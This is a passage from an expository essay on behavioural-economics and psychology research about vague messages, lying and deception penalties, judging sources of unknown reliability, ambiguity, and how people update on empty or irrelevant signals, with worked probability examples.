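Leaders told the plain truth equally often in both treatments, so vague messages seem to have replaced lies rather than honest answers. When the value was high, leaders were vague only 19% of the time, so a vague message roughly doubled the odds that the value was medium rather than high.

Followers didn't seem to notice. When only exact messages were allowed and the leader had contributed, 33% of followers contributed after "medium" and 84% after "high". When vague messages were also available, 74% contributed after "medium", 87% after "high", 71% after "medium or high" and 79% after a blank message. Followers seem to have paid attention to the leader's actions and mostly ignored her messages. With only four independent groups in each treatment, the experiment could have missed a moderate response to the messages. The pairs' total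 earnings were about the same with exact messages, vague messages and no messages.

A follower who paid attention should have taken "medium or high" as bad news about the project, but also as some evidence that the leader minded lying. If the value was medium, a leader who didn't mind lying could have said "high".

People also care whether others can see them being evasive. Sun and Papadokonstantaki (2023), in *Lying Aversion and Vague Communication*, showed each participant a random number from 1 to 10 and paid more for reporting higher numbers. In one task, participants could report several numbers, and the experimenter picked one at random to set the payment. Someone who had seen a 3 could report "3 or 10", which was true and paid 6.5 on average. When participants were anonymous, allowing such reports reduced lying but raised the average number reported. Most of those who gave vague reports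 used this obvious combination of the true number and 10.

Participants were vague more often when the experimenter could identify them, but far fewer of those who were vague used the obvious combination. Sun and Papadokonstantaki suggest that participants may have expected that combination to look like a lie. If so, they were trying to protect a reputation for honesty by making their vagueness harder to recognize.

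Vague messages can also improve communication. Sun and Papadokonstantaki cite an experiment by Wood (2022), in which receivers got more accurate information when senders could choose between exact and vague messages. There were five possible states, and senders wanted receivers to overestimate the actual one. When senders had to name one number, only 15% of their messages were true, and they claimed the highest state 51% of the time. When they could also name a range of three numbers, they did so 45% of the time, and 57% of those ranges contained the true state. Claims of the highest state fell to 34% and became more reliable, because some senders who would have exaggerated chose a range instead. Receivers also relied on the messages more.

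Deversi and colleagues found that vagueness hurt naive receivers, but their senders couldn't lie, so a vague range often replaced an exact, true answer. In Wood's experiment, it often replaced a false number. Serra-Garcia and colleagues' leaders also used vagueness instead of lies, but their followers could see the leader's contribution and made little use of her words. A ban on vague answers is therefore more likely to help when listeners can check exact ones, because otherwise senders may respond by lying.

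### Refusals and dodged questions

Receivers in these experiments were not asked how honest they thought the sender was. Research on direct questions does cover this, and it suggests that listeners judge the facts and the speaker separately.

Wharton Executive Education's *The Art of Deflection* (2020) quotes the psychologist Maurice Schweitzer as saying that a job applicant who doesn't answer an interviewer's question about other offers probably doesn't have any. Schweitzer also found that declining to answer lowers trust and liking. The inference that the applicant has no other offers is an example of unravelling. It doesn't require the applicant to be dishonest, because an honest person with no other offers might prefer not to say so.

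In *The economic and interpersonal consequences of deflecting direct questions* (2019), Bitterly and Schweitzer report eight experiments on deflection, a less harmful way to avoid answering a question by asking another in return. The applicant might say, "Are you about to make me an offer?" An honest answer can weaken his bargaining position, a lie can damage his reputation if it comes out, and a refusal makes people like and trust him less. In a poster on the same research, Bitterly and Schweitzer (2017) conclude that deflection can reduce all three harms. They argue that it relies on the norm that people should answer direct questions, although the person deflecting has broken that norm.

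If the same people refused and deflected for the same reasons, a Bayesian would draw the same conclusions from both. The difference in trust suggests either that listeners think the people who deflect differ from those who refuse, or that they react to how the speaker avoids the question. An interviewer busy answering the applicant's question may also not wonder why he didn't answer hers.

Another set of experiments, by John, Barasz and Norton, comes close to separating obfuscation from noise. In one of them, according to Discover magazine, participants rated potential dates who had filled in a questionnaire about good deeds, such as giving blood. Some dates had chosen to leave questions blank, and others were missing answers because of a computer error. Participants felt somewhat warmer towards those whose answers the computer had lost than towards those who had left blanks, but they still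 preferred people with complete answers.

A computer error gives no evidence about someone's character, so the extra dislike of people who chose not to answer suggests that participants were judging that choice. Participants could prefer complete answers to lost ones without distrusting anyone, because someone who is known to give blood is a better prospect than someone who might or might not.

Lower trust ratings don't show that people who refuse to answer are less trustworthy. Listeners may resent the refusal or not think of innocent reasons for it. To find out whether the ratings are accurate, an experimenter would need to measure how honest people who refuse are and compare them with those who answer.

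### Punishing lies or punishing deception

A college that ranks tenth can truthfully advertise itself as "top ten", so a penalty for false statements wouldn't apply, but a penalty for misleading people might. In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) compare these two penalties when language is imperfect. Every report in their model is an exact number, but even a literally true report can mislead.

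Suppose a manager reports his company's value to investors. The accounting rules prescribe a figure that differs from the true value by some error. For instance, they might count research spending as a pure loss when the manager knows that it has produced something valuable. Bertomeu and Cheynel call this error language noise. Unlike a lost pigeon, the manager can see it, and he can decide how much of it to pass on. If s is his own information about the value, x is the error and r is his report, his payoff is

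investors' estimate − (c/2)(r − s − x)² − (e/2)(investors' estimate − his own estimate)²

He wants investors to think the company is valuable. He bears a lying cost, with weight c, like the one in Kartik's model but measured from the figure the rules prescribe. He also bears a deception cost, with weight e, for leaving investors with an estimate that differs from his own.

They look for equilibria in which the report rises in a straight line with s and x, and investors allow for this. If the manager knows the true value exactly, and the value and the error both have a variance of 1, their equations give:

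| Lying cost c | Deception cost e | Share of the error he passes on | Average exaggeration | Investors' remaining uncertainty | Manager's expected penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 0.13 | 50% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 72% | 0.62 | 28% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 93% | 0.13 | 44% | 0.27 |
| 1 | 10 | 11% | 0.91 | 1% | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 11% | 9.10 | 1% | 4.18 |

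If the manager faces only a penalty for lying, he follows the rules and adds a fixed exaggeration. Investors know how much he adds and subtract it, but they can't remove the error. Raising the penalty makes him exaggerate less, but investors learn nothing more about the company.

A deception cost gives him a reason to correct the error, even though the corrected report is false under the rules. Investors then learn more from his report and respond to it more strongly, which increases his temptation to exaggerate. But they can predict the exaggeration, so it doesn't mislead them. Raising the lying cost here does harm because it pushes him back towards the prescribed figure and its error.

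In the last row, as the lying cost shrinks towards zero, investors learn almost everything, but the manager's exaggeration and expected penalties grow without limit. In practice, he would probably refuse to report at all. If the lying cost is exactly zero, the only equilibrium of this kind is babbling, in which his reports are unrelated to the facts. He could still convey some information by reporting coarse intervals, as Crawford and Sobel's official does. Bertomeu and Cheynel warn against taking the limit literally.

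They find that, with only these two penalties, combining a very high penalty for deception with a moderate one for lying gets nearly full information at the lowest expected penalties. In the example, the manager's expected penalties then approach 1. Those penalties can fall almost to zero if reports that are both false and misleading carry an extra penalty and reports that are only one or the other are treated more leniently.

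Deception is harder to police than lying. A regulator can check a report against the accounting rules, but to prove deception she must work out what investors believed and what the manager knew.

The investors in this model also know exactly what the manager wants, so his reports never change their trust in him. In an extension, they are unsure how much he gains from a high valuation, so they can't tell how much exaggeration to subtract. A higher lying cost can then make his reports more informative, because it limits how far his unknown motives can distort them.

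## A source of unknown reliability

Investors who are unsure what a manager wants can at least assume that he knows his own company, but a listener often can't tell whether a source knows anything. Suppose a woman finds a mushroom and thinks there is an 80% chance that it's edible. A passer-by tells her it's poisonous. He has no reason to lie, but she thinks he is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right 50% of the time.

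She has four possibilities to weigh:

| Possibility | Chance beforehand | Chance he says "poisonous" | Chance of both | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, edible | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.105 |
| Expert, poisonous | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.237 |
| Guesser, edible | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.526 |
| Guesser, poisonous | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.132 |

Adding up the rows gives a 0.63 chance that the mushroom is edible, down from 0.80, and a 0.34 chance that he is an expert, down from 0.50. If he had said "edible", those chances would have risen to 0.90 and 0.60.

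She has lowered her trust in him without checking anything. Given what she believes about the mushroom, an expert had a 26% chance of saying "poisonous" and a guesser had a 50% chance, so his answer is evidence that he is guessing. If he is, whether her trust rises to 0.60 or falls to 0.34 depends only on whether his coin agrees with her. If she had started with no view about the mushroom, neither answer would have changed her trust.

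When she is wrong about the mushroom, this way of judging people leads her, on average, to trust an expert less than a guesser. If the mushroom is poisonous, an expert tells her so nine times in ten, and her trust in him afterwards averages 0.37, compared with 0.47 for a guesser. Francetich and Kreps proved that honest and well-informed sources still gain trust on average, but that average covers both edible and poisonous mushrooms, and she thinks edible ones are four times as likely.

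*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* finds that, when people hear competing sources, those who already know more are better at picking out the expert. It concludes that hearing competing sources may widen the gap between well-informed and badly informed audiences.

### Why surprising messages lose force

Noor and Yang (2026) give the general rule in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*. A listener has two accounts of how a source produces its messages, one that she trusts to some degree and an alternative. Her trust in the first rises only if the message she got was more likely under it than under the alternative. Her new belief is an average of what she would conclude under each account, weighted by her updated trust.

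Two messages with the same likelihood ratio can therefore have different effects. Noor and Yang's example is a text message that seems to come from a sibling and asks for money. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that your sister needs money and a 1% chance that a scammer has got hold of her number and is certain to ask for some. If she often texts, she might ask this way 50% of the time when she needs money and 5% of the time when she doesn't. If she hardly ever texts, she might ask 0.5% and 0.05% of the time. In both cases, she is ten times as likely to ask if she needs money. But the request raises the chance that she needs it to 49% in the first case and only 14% in the second, where a scam is the more likely explanation. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Saeed in which people updated less, on average, when a signal with the same likelihood ratio was rarer.

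Doubt about a source can also make a rational listener look biased. If the woman knew that the passer-by was an expert, his saying "poisonous" would lower her belief that the mushroom is edible to 0.31. Because she does not know this, her belief falls only to 0.63, and an observer who knows he is an expert may conclude that she is stubborn.

She may even appear to favour what she already believes. Suppose she asks about many mushrooms, thinks each is 80% likely to be edible, and 80% of them are. The passers-by are all experts, but she gives each only a 50% chance of being one. Her belief afterwards averages 83%. For mushrooms that she thinks are only 20% likely to be edible, it averages 17%. The rule that a rational listener's average belief shouldn't move assumes that she knows how often each message comes. Here, the experts agree with her more often than she expects.

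### Using the same message twice

The woman in the example uses the passer-by's answer once, to update all four possibilities together. She could easily make the mistake of counting it twice. She would first decide that he is probably a guesser, since he said something she doubts, and then use this lower opinion of him to decide how seriously to take his answer. Hsiaw and Cheng (2016) call this mistake pre-screening in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*.

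In the example, she would first lower her trust to 0.34 and then use that figure to weigh the same answer. Her belief that the mushroom is edible would fall to 0.70 instead of 0.63. If he had agreed with her, her belief would have risen to 0.92 instead of 0.90.

These errors are small, but they add up. Suppose she starts with no view about the mushroom and asks ten passers-by, who alternately say "edible" and "poisonous". Each is equally likely to be an expert or a guesser, and she judges each one only as he speaks. The answers should cancel out, but if she pre-screens them, the result depends on which one she heard first:

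| Passers-by so far | Belief that it's edible if "edible" came first | Belief if "poisonous" came first | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

The first "edible" raises her belief to 0.70. The next passer-by disagrees, so she thinks he is more likely to be guessing and gives his answer less weight than she gave the first. Two people who heard the same ten answers in opposite orders end up with very different beliefs, and each thinks the other trusted the wrong passers-by.

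More evidence may not bring them back into agreement. Once she is 90% sure that the mushroom is edible, she tends to become even surer, although it's poisonous and 70% of the passers-by she meets next tell her so. She dismisses most of them as guessers and takes the rest seriously. This matches Hsiaw and Cheng's conclusion that first impressions of an expert's credibility can cause lasting disagreement, even among people who start with the same beliefs and receive the same information. An earlier version of their paper adds that too little trust is difficult to undo.

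Pre-screening could also explain a finding by Lord, Ross and Lepper. They gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same mixed evidence about whether it deters crime, and both groups became more convinced of what they already believed. A Bayesian who hears one "edible" and one "poisonous" from two equally credible strangers returns to her original belief. A pre-screener who started at 0.80 ends at 0.86 or 0.88, depending on which message came first, and one who started at 0.20 ends at 0.14 or 0.12.

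However, the finding doesn't prove that people pre-screen. Noor and Yang show that listeners who use Bayes' rule correctly can also draw opposite conclusions from mixed evidence if they have different ideas about what an unreliable source would say. If everyone has the same idea, mixed evidence can't strengthen both sides' beliefs.

### Is it reasonable to judge people by what they say?

Some philosophers of testimony think that an implausible statement should count against the speaker even if it might be true. If a stranger says that the Earth is flat, you probably trust him less, without waiting for proof. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model of this idea is much like the mushroom example, except that their reliable source is always right. In a related model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, a source can be anything from perfectly reliable to perfectly wrong. If it is usually wrong,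 the listener should believe the opposite of what it reports. That makes sense for a source that is honest but confused, but not for an enemy like the commander's informant.

People do seem to judge sources this way. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked 131 people to rate the reliability of various speakers from 0 to 10, before and after reading a claim by each. In one case, either a nurse or a drug addict recommended plenty to drink or valium for a bad cough. Expected claims raised the ratings by about 0.45 points, and unexpected ones lowered them by about 1.1. When Collins and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 people from another pool, expected claims had a similar effect, but the result for unexpected claims was inconclusive.

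In two other experiments, participants rated how convincing they found the claims themselves. When an unreliable speaker made the claims, the ratings fell by 0.7 points in one experiment and 1.7 in the other. Collins and colleagues take this as evidence for Olsson and Angere's model, because a coin-tosser's claim shouldn't change anyone's mind. But a drug addict who recommends valium is a special case, and some participants may have been rating how persuasive the whole scene was.

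A speaker who loses trust by saying something implausible can regain it if others agree with him. Suppose a second and a third stranger, with no connection to the first, also say that the mushroom is poisonous. The woman's trust in the first passer-by falls from 0.50 to 0.34 when he speaks, then rises to 0.44 and 0.53 as the others agree. Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts this U-shaped path, and an experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch supports it. The recovery depends on the strangers being independent. If they all learned about mushrooms from the same bad book, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

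In a single step, the listener can use her belief about the mushroom to judge the passer-by and use his answer to revise that belief without circularity, provided that she does both at once, as in the table. Over several steps it is easy to go wrong, because the two judgements stay linked. After one "poisonous", the mushroom is edible with probability 0.31 if the passer-by is an expert and 0.80 if he is a guesser. A listener who remembers only the overall figures, 0.63 that the mushroom is edible and 0.34 that the man is an expert, no longer knows how one depends on the other. If he takes a second, separate look and says "edible", she should return to 0.80, but from those two figures she would get 0.75. If he had given the same answers in the opposite order, the same shortcut would give her 0.77.

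Olsson's equations have this problem when a listener applies them repeatedly. von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, tested them in simulations of 50 agents who got evidence from the world and from each other. When the evidence was right 66% of the time, agents who adjusted their trust moved towards the truth faster at first, but agents who never adjusted it later overtook them. In some runs, the agents who adjusted their trust split into lasting camps with opposite beliefs, because each camp treated the other's statements as evidence for its own view. The equations alone produced this split, since the agents had no motive to protect their opinions.

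In earlier simulations, agents who didn't communicate gained little from adjusting their trust, and did slightly worse than the others when their evidence was good. They did somewhat better if they started with some accurate knowledge. This fits the mushroom example, where her prior helps her judge strangers only to the extent that it is accurate.

A safer method is to judge sources by results, as the commander did when she compared her informant's reports with the attacks. But she has to be able to observe the results, and von Sydow and colleagues point out that she also has to trust her observations. Someone checking whether a pregnancy test works, for example, can't see a pregnancy directly, only signs of it and later a baby. Such evidence is usually good enough in practice. The harder problem is that many claims are never checked, and a listener may then have only their plausibility to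 judge them by.

### When a message makes a precise belief vague

So far the listener could say how likely the source was to be right. If she can't, even a message about a fair coin can leave her with less precise beliefs than before.

Suppose a machine announces the result of a fair coin toss to a woman who can't see the coin. The machine either reports the result correctly or reports the opposite, and she has no idea how likely it is to be correct. Call that probability x. The probability of heads is then x if the machine announces heads and 1 − x if it announces tails. Since x could be anything from 0 to 1, either announcement widens her probability of heads from exactly one half to the whole range from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this dilation.

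Dilation doesn't contradict the rule that average beliefs stay the same. For any particular x, the two announcements are equally likely, so the average probability of heads is still one half. But she doesn't know x, and after either announcement she has to consider all its possible values.

The garbled messages at the start had a similar effect when the receiver didn't know how often untrustworthy senders garbled. Her trust began at exactly 0.30, and either a garbled or a clear message widened it to a range with values above and below 0.30.

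This matters most to people who dislike ambiguity, meaning uncertainty they can't express as a single probability. In the standard model, such a person values a bet by the worst probability she considers possible. If she doesn't mind ordinary risk, a $20 bet on heads is worth $10 to her before the announcement. If she thinks x is between 0.2 and 0.8, the bet is worth only $4 afterwards. Betting on tails wouldn't help, because the worst case for tails is also 0.2. She should therefore pay to avoid hearing the machine, although she could have ignored it and kept her even chance of winning.

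### Do people react this way?

In *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019) tested this prediction. Participants valued a $20 bet on the colour of a ball from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours. In another question, the computer drew a ball, reported its colour as one of the two, and asked them to value the bet again. Whether the report was true depended on a chip drawn from a bag with unknown proportions of two colours. Shishkin and Ortoleva also measured participants' attitudes to ambiguity by comparing what they would pay to bet on urns with known and unknown contents.

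In theory, people who disliked ambiguity should have valued the bet less after the message. Most of them didn't change their valuation, and those who disliked ambiguity more were no more likely to change it. They also typically valued getting the message at zero, when they should have paid to avoid it. People who liked ambiguity behaved more as the theory predicts, and valued the bet much more highly after the message.

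Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest that the first group may update differently from the standard model. For instance, they may choose a plan before hearing the message and stick to it, or they may see that the message can only confuse them and ignore it. Ignoring free information might help someone whose beliefs would dilate, although it never helps a Bayesian.

A study by Kops and Pasichnichenko suggests the opposite. *Reacting to ambiguous messages* (Kellner, Le Quement and Riener, 2022) reports that the study's participants chose between two similar bets and then got a message of this kind, relevant only to the second. The second bet paid slightly more whatever happened, yet people preferred the first. They also preferred not to get the message when they had the choice. If people could always ignore a message that might mislead them, they should have taken the bet that paid more. The two studies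 asked for different kinds of decisions, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

### Messages of unknown strength

A listener may know which way a message should shift her beliefs but not by how much. In *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, Epstein and Halevy (2019) give the example of an urn that holds either nine red balls and one black or the reverse, depending on a fair coin toss. Someone fills a second urn with the same contents plus either no extra balls or 45 of each colour, without saying which, and draws a ball from it. If the ball is red, the chance that the next ball from the first urn will be red rises from 0.5 to 0.82 with no extra balls, but only to 0.53 with them. If it's black, the chance falls to 0.18 or 0.47.

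Someone who wants to bet on red may be cautious whichever ball she sees. She treats a red ball as weak evidence, which puts her chance of winning at 0.53, and a black ball as strong evidence, which puts it at 0.18. The two colors are equally likely, so the average is about 0.36, well below the 0.50 she started with. She would be just as pessimistic if she were betting on black. She is using one interpretation for good news and another for bad, which no Bayesian could do.

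Epstein and Halevy's experiment compared people who knew how strong the evidence was with people who didn't. Both groups departed from Bayes' rule, but those who didn't know departed from it significantly more. Participants' reactions were also related to how they felt about uncertainty in the first urn. Shishkin and Ortoleva describe an experiment by Liang in which people reacted too little to evidence of uncertain accuracy, especially when it was good news. A cautious listener would also react too little to good news, but she would react strongly to bad news.

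### Being ambiguous on purpose

A sender may be able to use ambiguous messages to influence listeners if such messages make them predictably cautious. Kellner and colleagues tested how 119 students in Mannheim and Düsseldorf responded to messages about a number. A computer picked the number from 0 to 100, and participants earned more the closer their guess was. One symbol always meant that the number was below 50. If it was higher, the computer sent one of two other symbols. In one version, one of these meant "between 50 and 86" and the other meant "above 86", but the colour of a ball from an urn determined which was which.

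If the urn contains equal numbers of each colour, either symbol means only that the number is at least 50, so the best guess is 75. If the participant knows nothing about the urn, 75 is risky because it misses by about 10 on average if the number is below 86 but by 18 if it is above. A guess of 80 misses by 13 on average in both cases, so a participant who cares only about the worst case chooses 80. If the dividing line were 96 instead of 86, she would guess about 84, and if it were 54, she would guess about 66.

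Participants guessed higher when the dividing line was higher. Part of the reason was anchoring, a tendency to guess close to any number someone mentions. Kellner and colleagues controlled for anchoring and looked at the 48% of participants who handled simple messages well. Among those who disliked ambiguity and didn't know what was in the urn, raising the line by 10 points raised the average guess by about 1.3. If these participants had cared only about the worst case, their average guess would have risen by about 4.

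The effect seemed absent among people who were neutral towards ambiguity, as the theory predicts. But among people who disliked ambiguity and knew the urn was half and half, the estimate was 1.0, with a wide margin of error. Some of the effect may therefore come from a dislike of complicated probabilities rather than from ambiguity itself.

An adviser who wants the listener to guess high could benefit from this caution, much as the biased official benefited when the minister couldn't tell whether a memo had gone missing. Kellner and Le Quement showed in earlier theoretical work that speaking ambiguously can reduce the conflict between a biased adviser and a listener, and so let the adviser reveal more.

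Much of this theory depends on listeners who make a plan and then abandon it when the message arrives. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues, 2026) asks whether ambiguity can help a sender if the listener sticks to her plan. In its example, a regulator tests banks that are equally likely to be healthy or weak. After good news, an investor makes an investment that suits healthy banks. After bad news, if she still thinks the banks have at least a 20% chance of being healthy, she makes a safer investment that is also good for the economy. Otherwise, she speculates against the banks, which the regulator wants to prevent.

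The regulator can keep the investor from speculating by using a fully accurate test three quarters of the time and an empty test, which always gives bad news, the rest of the time. If she doesn't know which test produced the result, bad news leaves exactly a 20% chance that the banks are healthy. If she is also unsure how likely each test is, and dislikes that uncertainty, she acts as if the empty test were more likely than it is, because that is the worse case for her. The regulator can then use the accurate test more than three quarters of the time without causing her to speculate, and both do better on average.

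Cheng and colleagues prove that this never works if the listener has only two possible actions. The sender must also commit in advance to how it will produce its messages, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor did.

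## Signals that people know to be empty

The investor who hears bad news from the regulator can't tell whether it came from the accurate test or the empty one. Someone who knows a signal is empty should have an easier time, because by Bayes' rule she shouldn't change her beliefs at all. Experimenters can create such signals by telling participants exactly how likely each signal is under every hypothesis, but many participants still change their beliefs after seeing an empty one.

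### Pleasant and unpleasant news about nothing

In *Expectation Formation Under Uninformative Signals*, Kieren and Weber (2025) found that people become more optimistic after pleasant empty signals and more pessimistic after unpleasant ones. According to their 2020 draft, they recruited 641 people online and showed them ten payoffs from an asset. After each payoff, participants estimated the probability that the asset was of the good kind.

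| Payoff | Chance if the asset is good | Chance if it is bad | Amount in the positive version | Amount in the negative version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 20% | +5 | +3 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | +1 | −1 |
| Low | 20% | 50% | −3 | −5 |

The medium payoff has a likelihood ratio of 1. Half of the participants saw it as a small gain and half as a small loss.

On average, participants moved their estimates by 7.45 percentage points after an informative payoff and by 2.21 after a medium one. Someone who starts at 50% should go to 71% after a high payoff, but Kieren and Weber's regression implies that participants went only to about 62%. They went to 56% after a medium gain and 44% after a medium loss.

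Wishful thinking doesn't fully explain this, because people reacted as strongly to the small loss as to the small gain. A wishful participant would have welcomed the gain as good news and discounted the loss. Participants may have confused a payoff they liked with one that a good asset was more likely to pay.

Having money at stake did affect how participants reacted, though. About half of them chose between the asset and a safe bond each round, while the others only made forecasts. The regression estimates imply that those who could invest reacted about twice as strongly to small gains as those who couldn't, but no more strongly to small losses, which does look like wishful thinking.

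Reactions also depended on what people already believed. Those who thought the asset was probably good hardly reacted to a small gain but became much less confident after a small loss, and pessimists did the reverse. Kieren and Weber conclude that people compare each payoff with what they expected. Some of the pattern could arise because participants also gave too little weight to their earlier beliefs. In the regression for the whole sample, someone who thinks the asset is 65% likely to be good moves to 67% after a small gain and to 54% after a small loss. But among participants who had invested, the asymmetry remains after Kieren and Weber account for this underweighting of earlier beliefs.

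### Irrelevant clues in a theft story

*Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) used empty signals that were neither pleasant nor unpleasant. In the experiment, at the University of Siena, 379 people tried to work out which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts, or which of two urns someone was drawing balls from. Participants knew that each of the ten rounds had a 45% chance of producing evidence for the right answer, a 30% chance of producing evidence for the wrong one and a 25% chance of producing neither.

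One group drew balls from an urn, where a white ball gave no information. A second group read a story about thefts with two suspects, and some of the clues had nothing to do with either suspect. A third group read the same story, but in place of each irrelevant clue they got a message that there was no new clue in that round.

| After an empty round | Urn | Story | Story without empty clues |
|---|---|---|---|
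| How often people changed their estimate | 64% | 76% | 62% |
| Average size of the change, in percentage points | 10.3 | 14.2 | 5.1 |
| Share of people who tended to go back towards 50% | 31% | 45% | 11% |

People changed their estimates 62% of the time even after reading that there was nothing new, so the number of changes is poor evidence that people misread a signal. Kieren and Weber's participants changed their estimates after 68% of medium payoffs, and some of those changes may have been equally aimless. The size and direction of the changes are better evidence. In the story with empty clues, people tended to move towards 50%, often all the way, even when they had been fairly sure who the thief was.

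Someone who returns to 50% after reading an irrelevant clue discards everything they learned from the earlier ones. Suppose four clues have pointed to the first suspect and none to the second. Each clue has a likelihood ratio of 45/30, or 1.5, so the odds that the first suspect is guilty are about 5 to 1, a probability of 84%. An irrelevant clue should leave that probability unchanged.

Albertazzi and colleagues simulated people who keep collecting evidence until they are confident enough to act. With a confidence threshold of 90%, the median number of rounds was 29 without empty clues and 41 with them. With a threshold of 95%, empty clues raised the median from 45 to 78. These results depend on people continuing to reset their beliefs at the same rate for many more rounds than the ten in the experiment.

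### How irrelevant details dilute relevant ones

Psychologists found something similar decades earlier. In a 1977 experiment by Troutman and Shanteau, which Kieren and Weber discuss, uninformative samples made people's probability estimates less extreme, as if people were averaging these samples with the informative ones. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley showed in 1981 that irrelevant details about a person weaken the effect of relevant ones, which psychologists call the dilution effect.

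In *The dilution effect* (Madsen, Hahn and Vorms, 2017), 200 people read about a fatal assault in Paris and rated how likely it was that the defendant had committed it. Some then learned that he had threatened the victim. Others learned this and also that he walked with long strides and liked bright clothes. The threats alone raised the average rating by 9 points out of 100, but adding the irrelevant details reduced the increase to 5. When the same statements came from named witnesses, the rating rose by 7 points without the irrelevant details and fell by 1 with them.

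In a second experiment, 100 people predicted how a jury would react. When a reliable witness described the threats and an unreliable one described the clothes, the second statement lowered the predicted belief in guilt from 72 to 64. When the witnesses swapped statements, there was no dilution. Madsen and colleagues conclude that it matters how reliable the person supplying the irrelevant detail is. But after the swap, the unreliable witness's account of the threats had lowered belief in guilt instead of raising it, so there was little for the description of the clothes to dilute.

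Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue instead that irrelevant details affect judgements by changing how well a person fits a category. Bright clothes might make a man seem less like a typical violent criminal. An equally irrelevant detail that suited the stereotype could strengthen the judgement.

### A pull towards even odds

Dilution could also happen because people give too little weight to what they believed before. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, write this as

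posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × likelihood ratio

where α is between 0 and 1. A Bayesian has an α of 1. If α is smaller, an empty signal moves the odds towards 1, which is a probability of 50%.

Benjamin and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Griffin and Tversky. Participants knew that a coin landed heads on either 60% or 40% of spins, and how likely each possibility was. They then learned the results of ten spins. Five heads and five tails are equally likely with either coin, but this is how the median answer changed:

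| Probability of the heads-biased coin beforehand | Median answer after five heads in ten spins |
|---|---|
| 10% | 23% |
| 33% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 67% | 55% |
| 90% | 60% |

Even supporting evidence could lower confidence. Participants who started at 90% and learned of six heads should have risen to 95%, but their median answer was 70%.

The average α across eight experiments in which people updated their beliefs several times is 0.88, so the pull is usually much weaker than in the last row of the table. The model also doesn't explain why the third group in Siena was so much less affected, since they had the same earlier beliefs to neglect. People may discount their earlier beliefs mainly when they think they have received something they need to interpret.

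### Weak signals and empty ones

People also misjudge signals that contain a little information. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, which were equally likely. The participants knew how many cards of each suit were in each deck, but the numbers were awkward, such as 202 out of 337. They usually knew which deck the card favoured, but had trouble working out by how much. Augenblick and colleagues' estimates imply the following typical answers:

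| Correct probability | Typical answer |
|---|---|
| 51% | 52% |
| 55% | 56% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 95% | 88% |

People treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as weaker than they were. Augenblick and colleagues argue that someone who knows the direction of a signal but is unsure of its strength will guess that its strength is moderate. They found the same pattern among basketball fans predicting the winner of a game, who made too much of baskets in the first quarter and too little of baskets in the last. Prices in sports betting and stock options also moved too much when news was weak. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) reaches a related conclusion with a model in which people overreact when signals are noisy and the situation is complex.

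People can recognise an empty signal when its emptiness is obvious, and they then rarely overreact to it. In an earlier version of their paper, Augenblick and colleagues report that 96% of answers were exactly 50% when the two decks had the same mix of suits, so the signal carried no information.

This is consistent with the other experiments. Their participants started at 50%, so a pull towards 50% would have had no effect, and the card was neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Kieren and Weber's medium payoff, by contrast, was a small gain, which people could mistake for weak evidence of a good asset. They may then overreact to it, as people do to other weak evidence.

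### When it is reasonable to look for relevance

People may also assume that anyone who tells them something has a reason to. Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, reported that irrelevant details about a product weakened the influence of relevant ones, but not when the experimenters cast doubt on whether the normal rules of conversation applied. Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed their data and found at most weak support for this explanation.

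Madsen and colleagues used witnesses partly to test whether dilution would occur when participants had less reason to think that the experimenter considered every statement important. It did, but participants could still reasonably have wondered why a short summary of a murder trial mentioned the defendant's clothes.

In ordinary conversation, it makes sense to ask why someone chose to say something irrelevant, because the choice itself can be evidence. Suppose a prosecutor can find incriminating evidence against 80% of guilty defendants and 40% of innocent ones, and talks about their clothes when he finds none. A juror who hears about clothes should cut the odds of guilt to a third of what they were, because the prosecutor talks about clothes with 20% of guilty defendants and 60% of innocent ones.

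This inference and a pull towards even odds would both lower the juror's estimate if she initially thought the defendant was 60% likely to be guilty. If she started at 30%, her inference from the prosecutor's remark should lower her estimate to 12.5%, whereas a pull towards even odds would raise it. Madsen and colleagues' participants mostly started around 60%, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

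In the Siena experiment, nobody chose the clues to communicate anything. Participants knew that an empty clue was equally likely whoever the thief was, so inferring anything from it was a mistake. They may have applied a habit that is sensible in conversation but didn't apply here. That would help to explain why the effect was stronger in the story than with the urn. But this habit can't easily explain why nearly a third of the urn group moved back towards 50% after a white ball, since drawing a ball involves no speaker. Albertazzi and colleagues leave the cause open.

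### From urns to honesty

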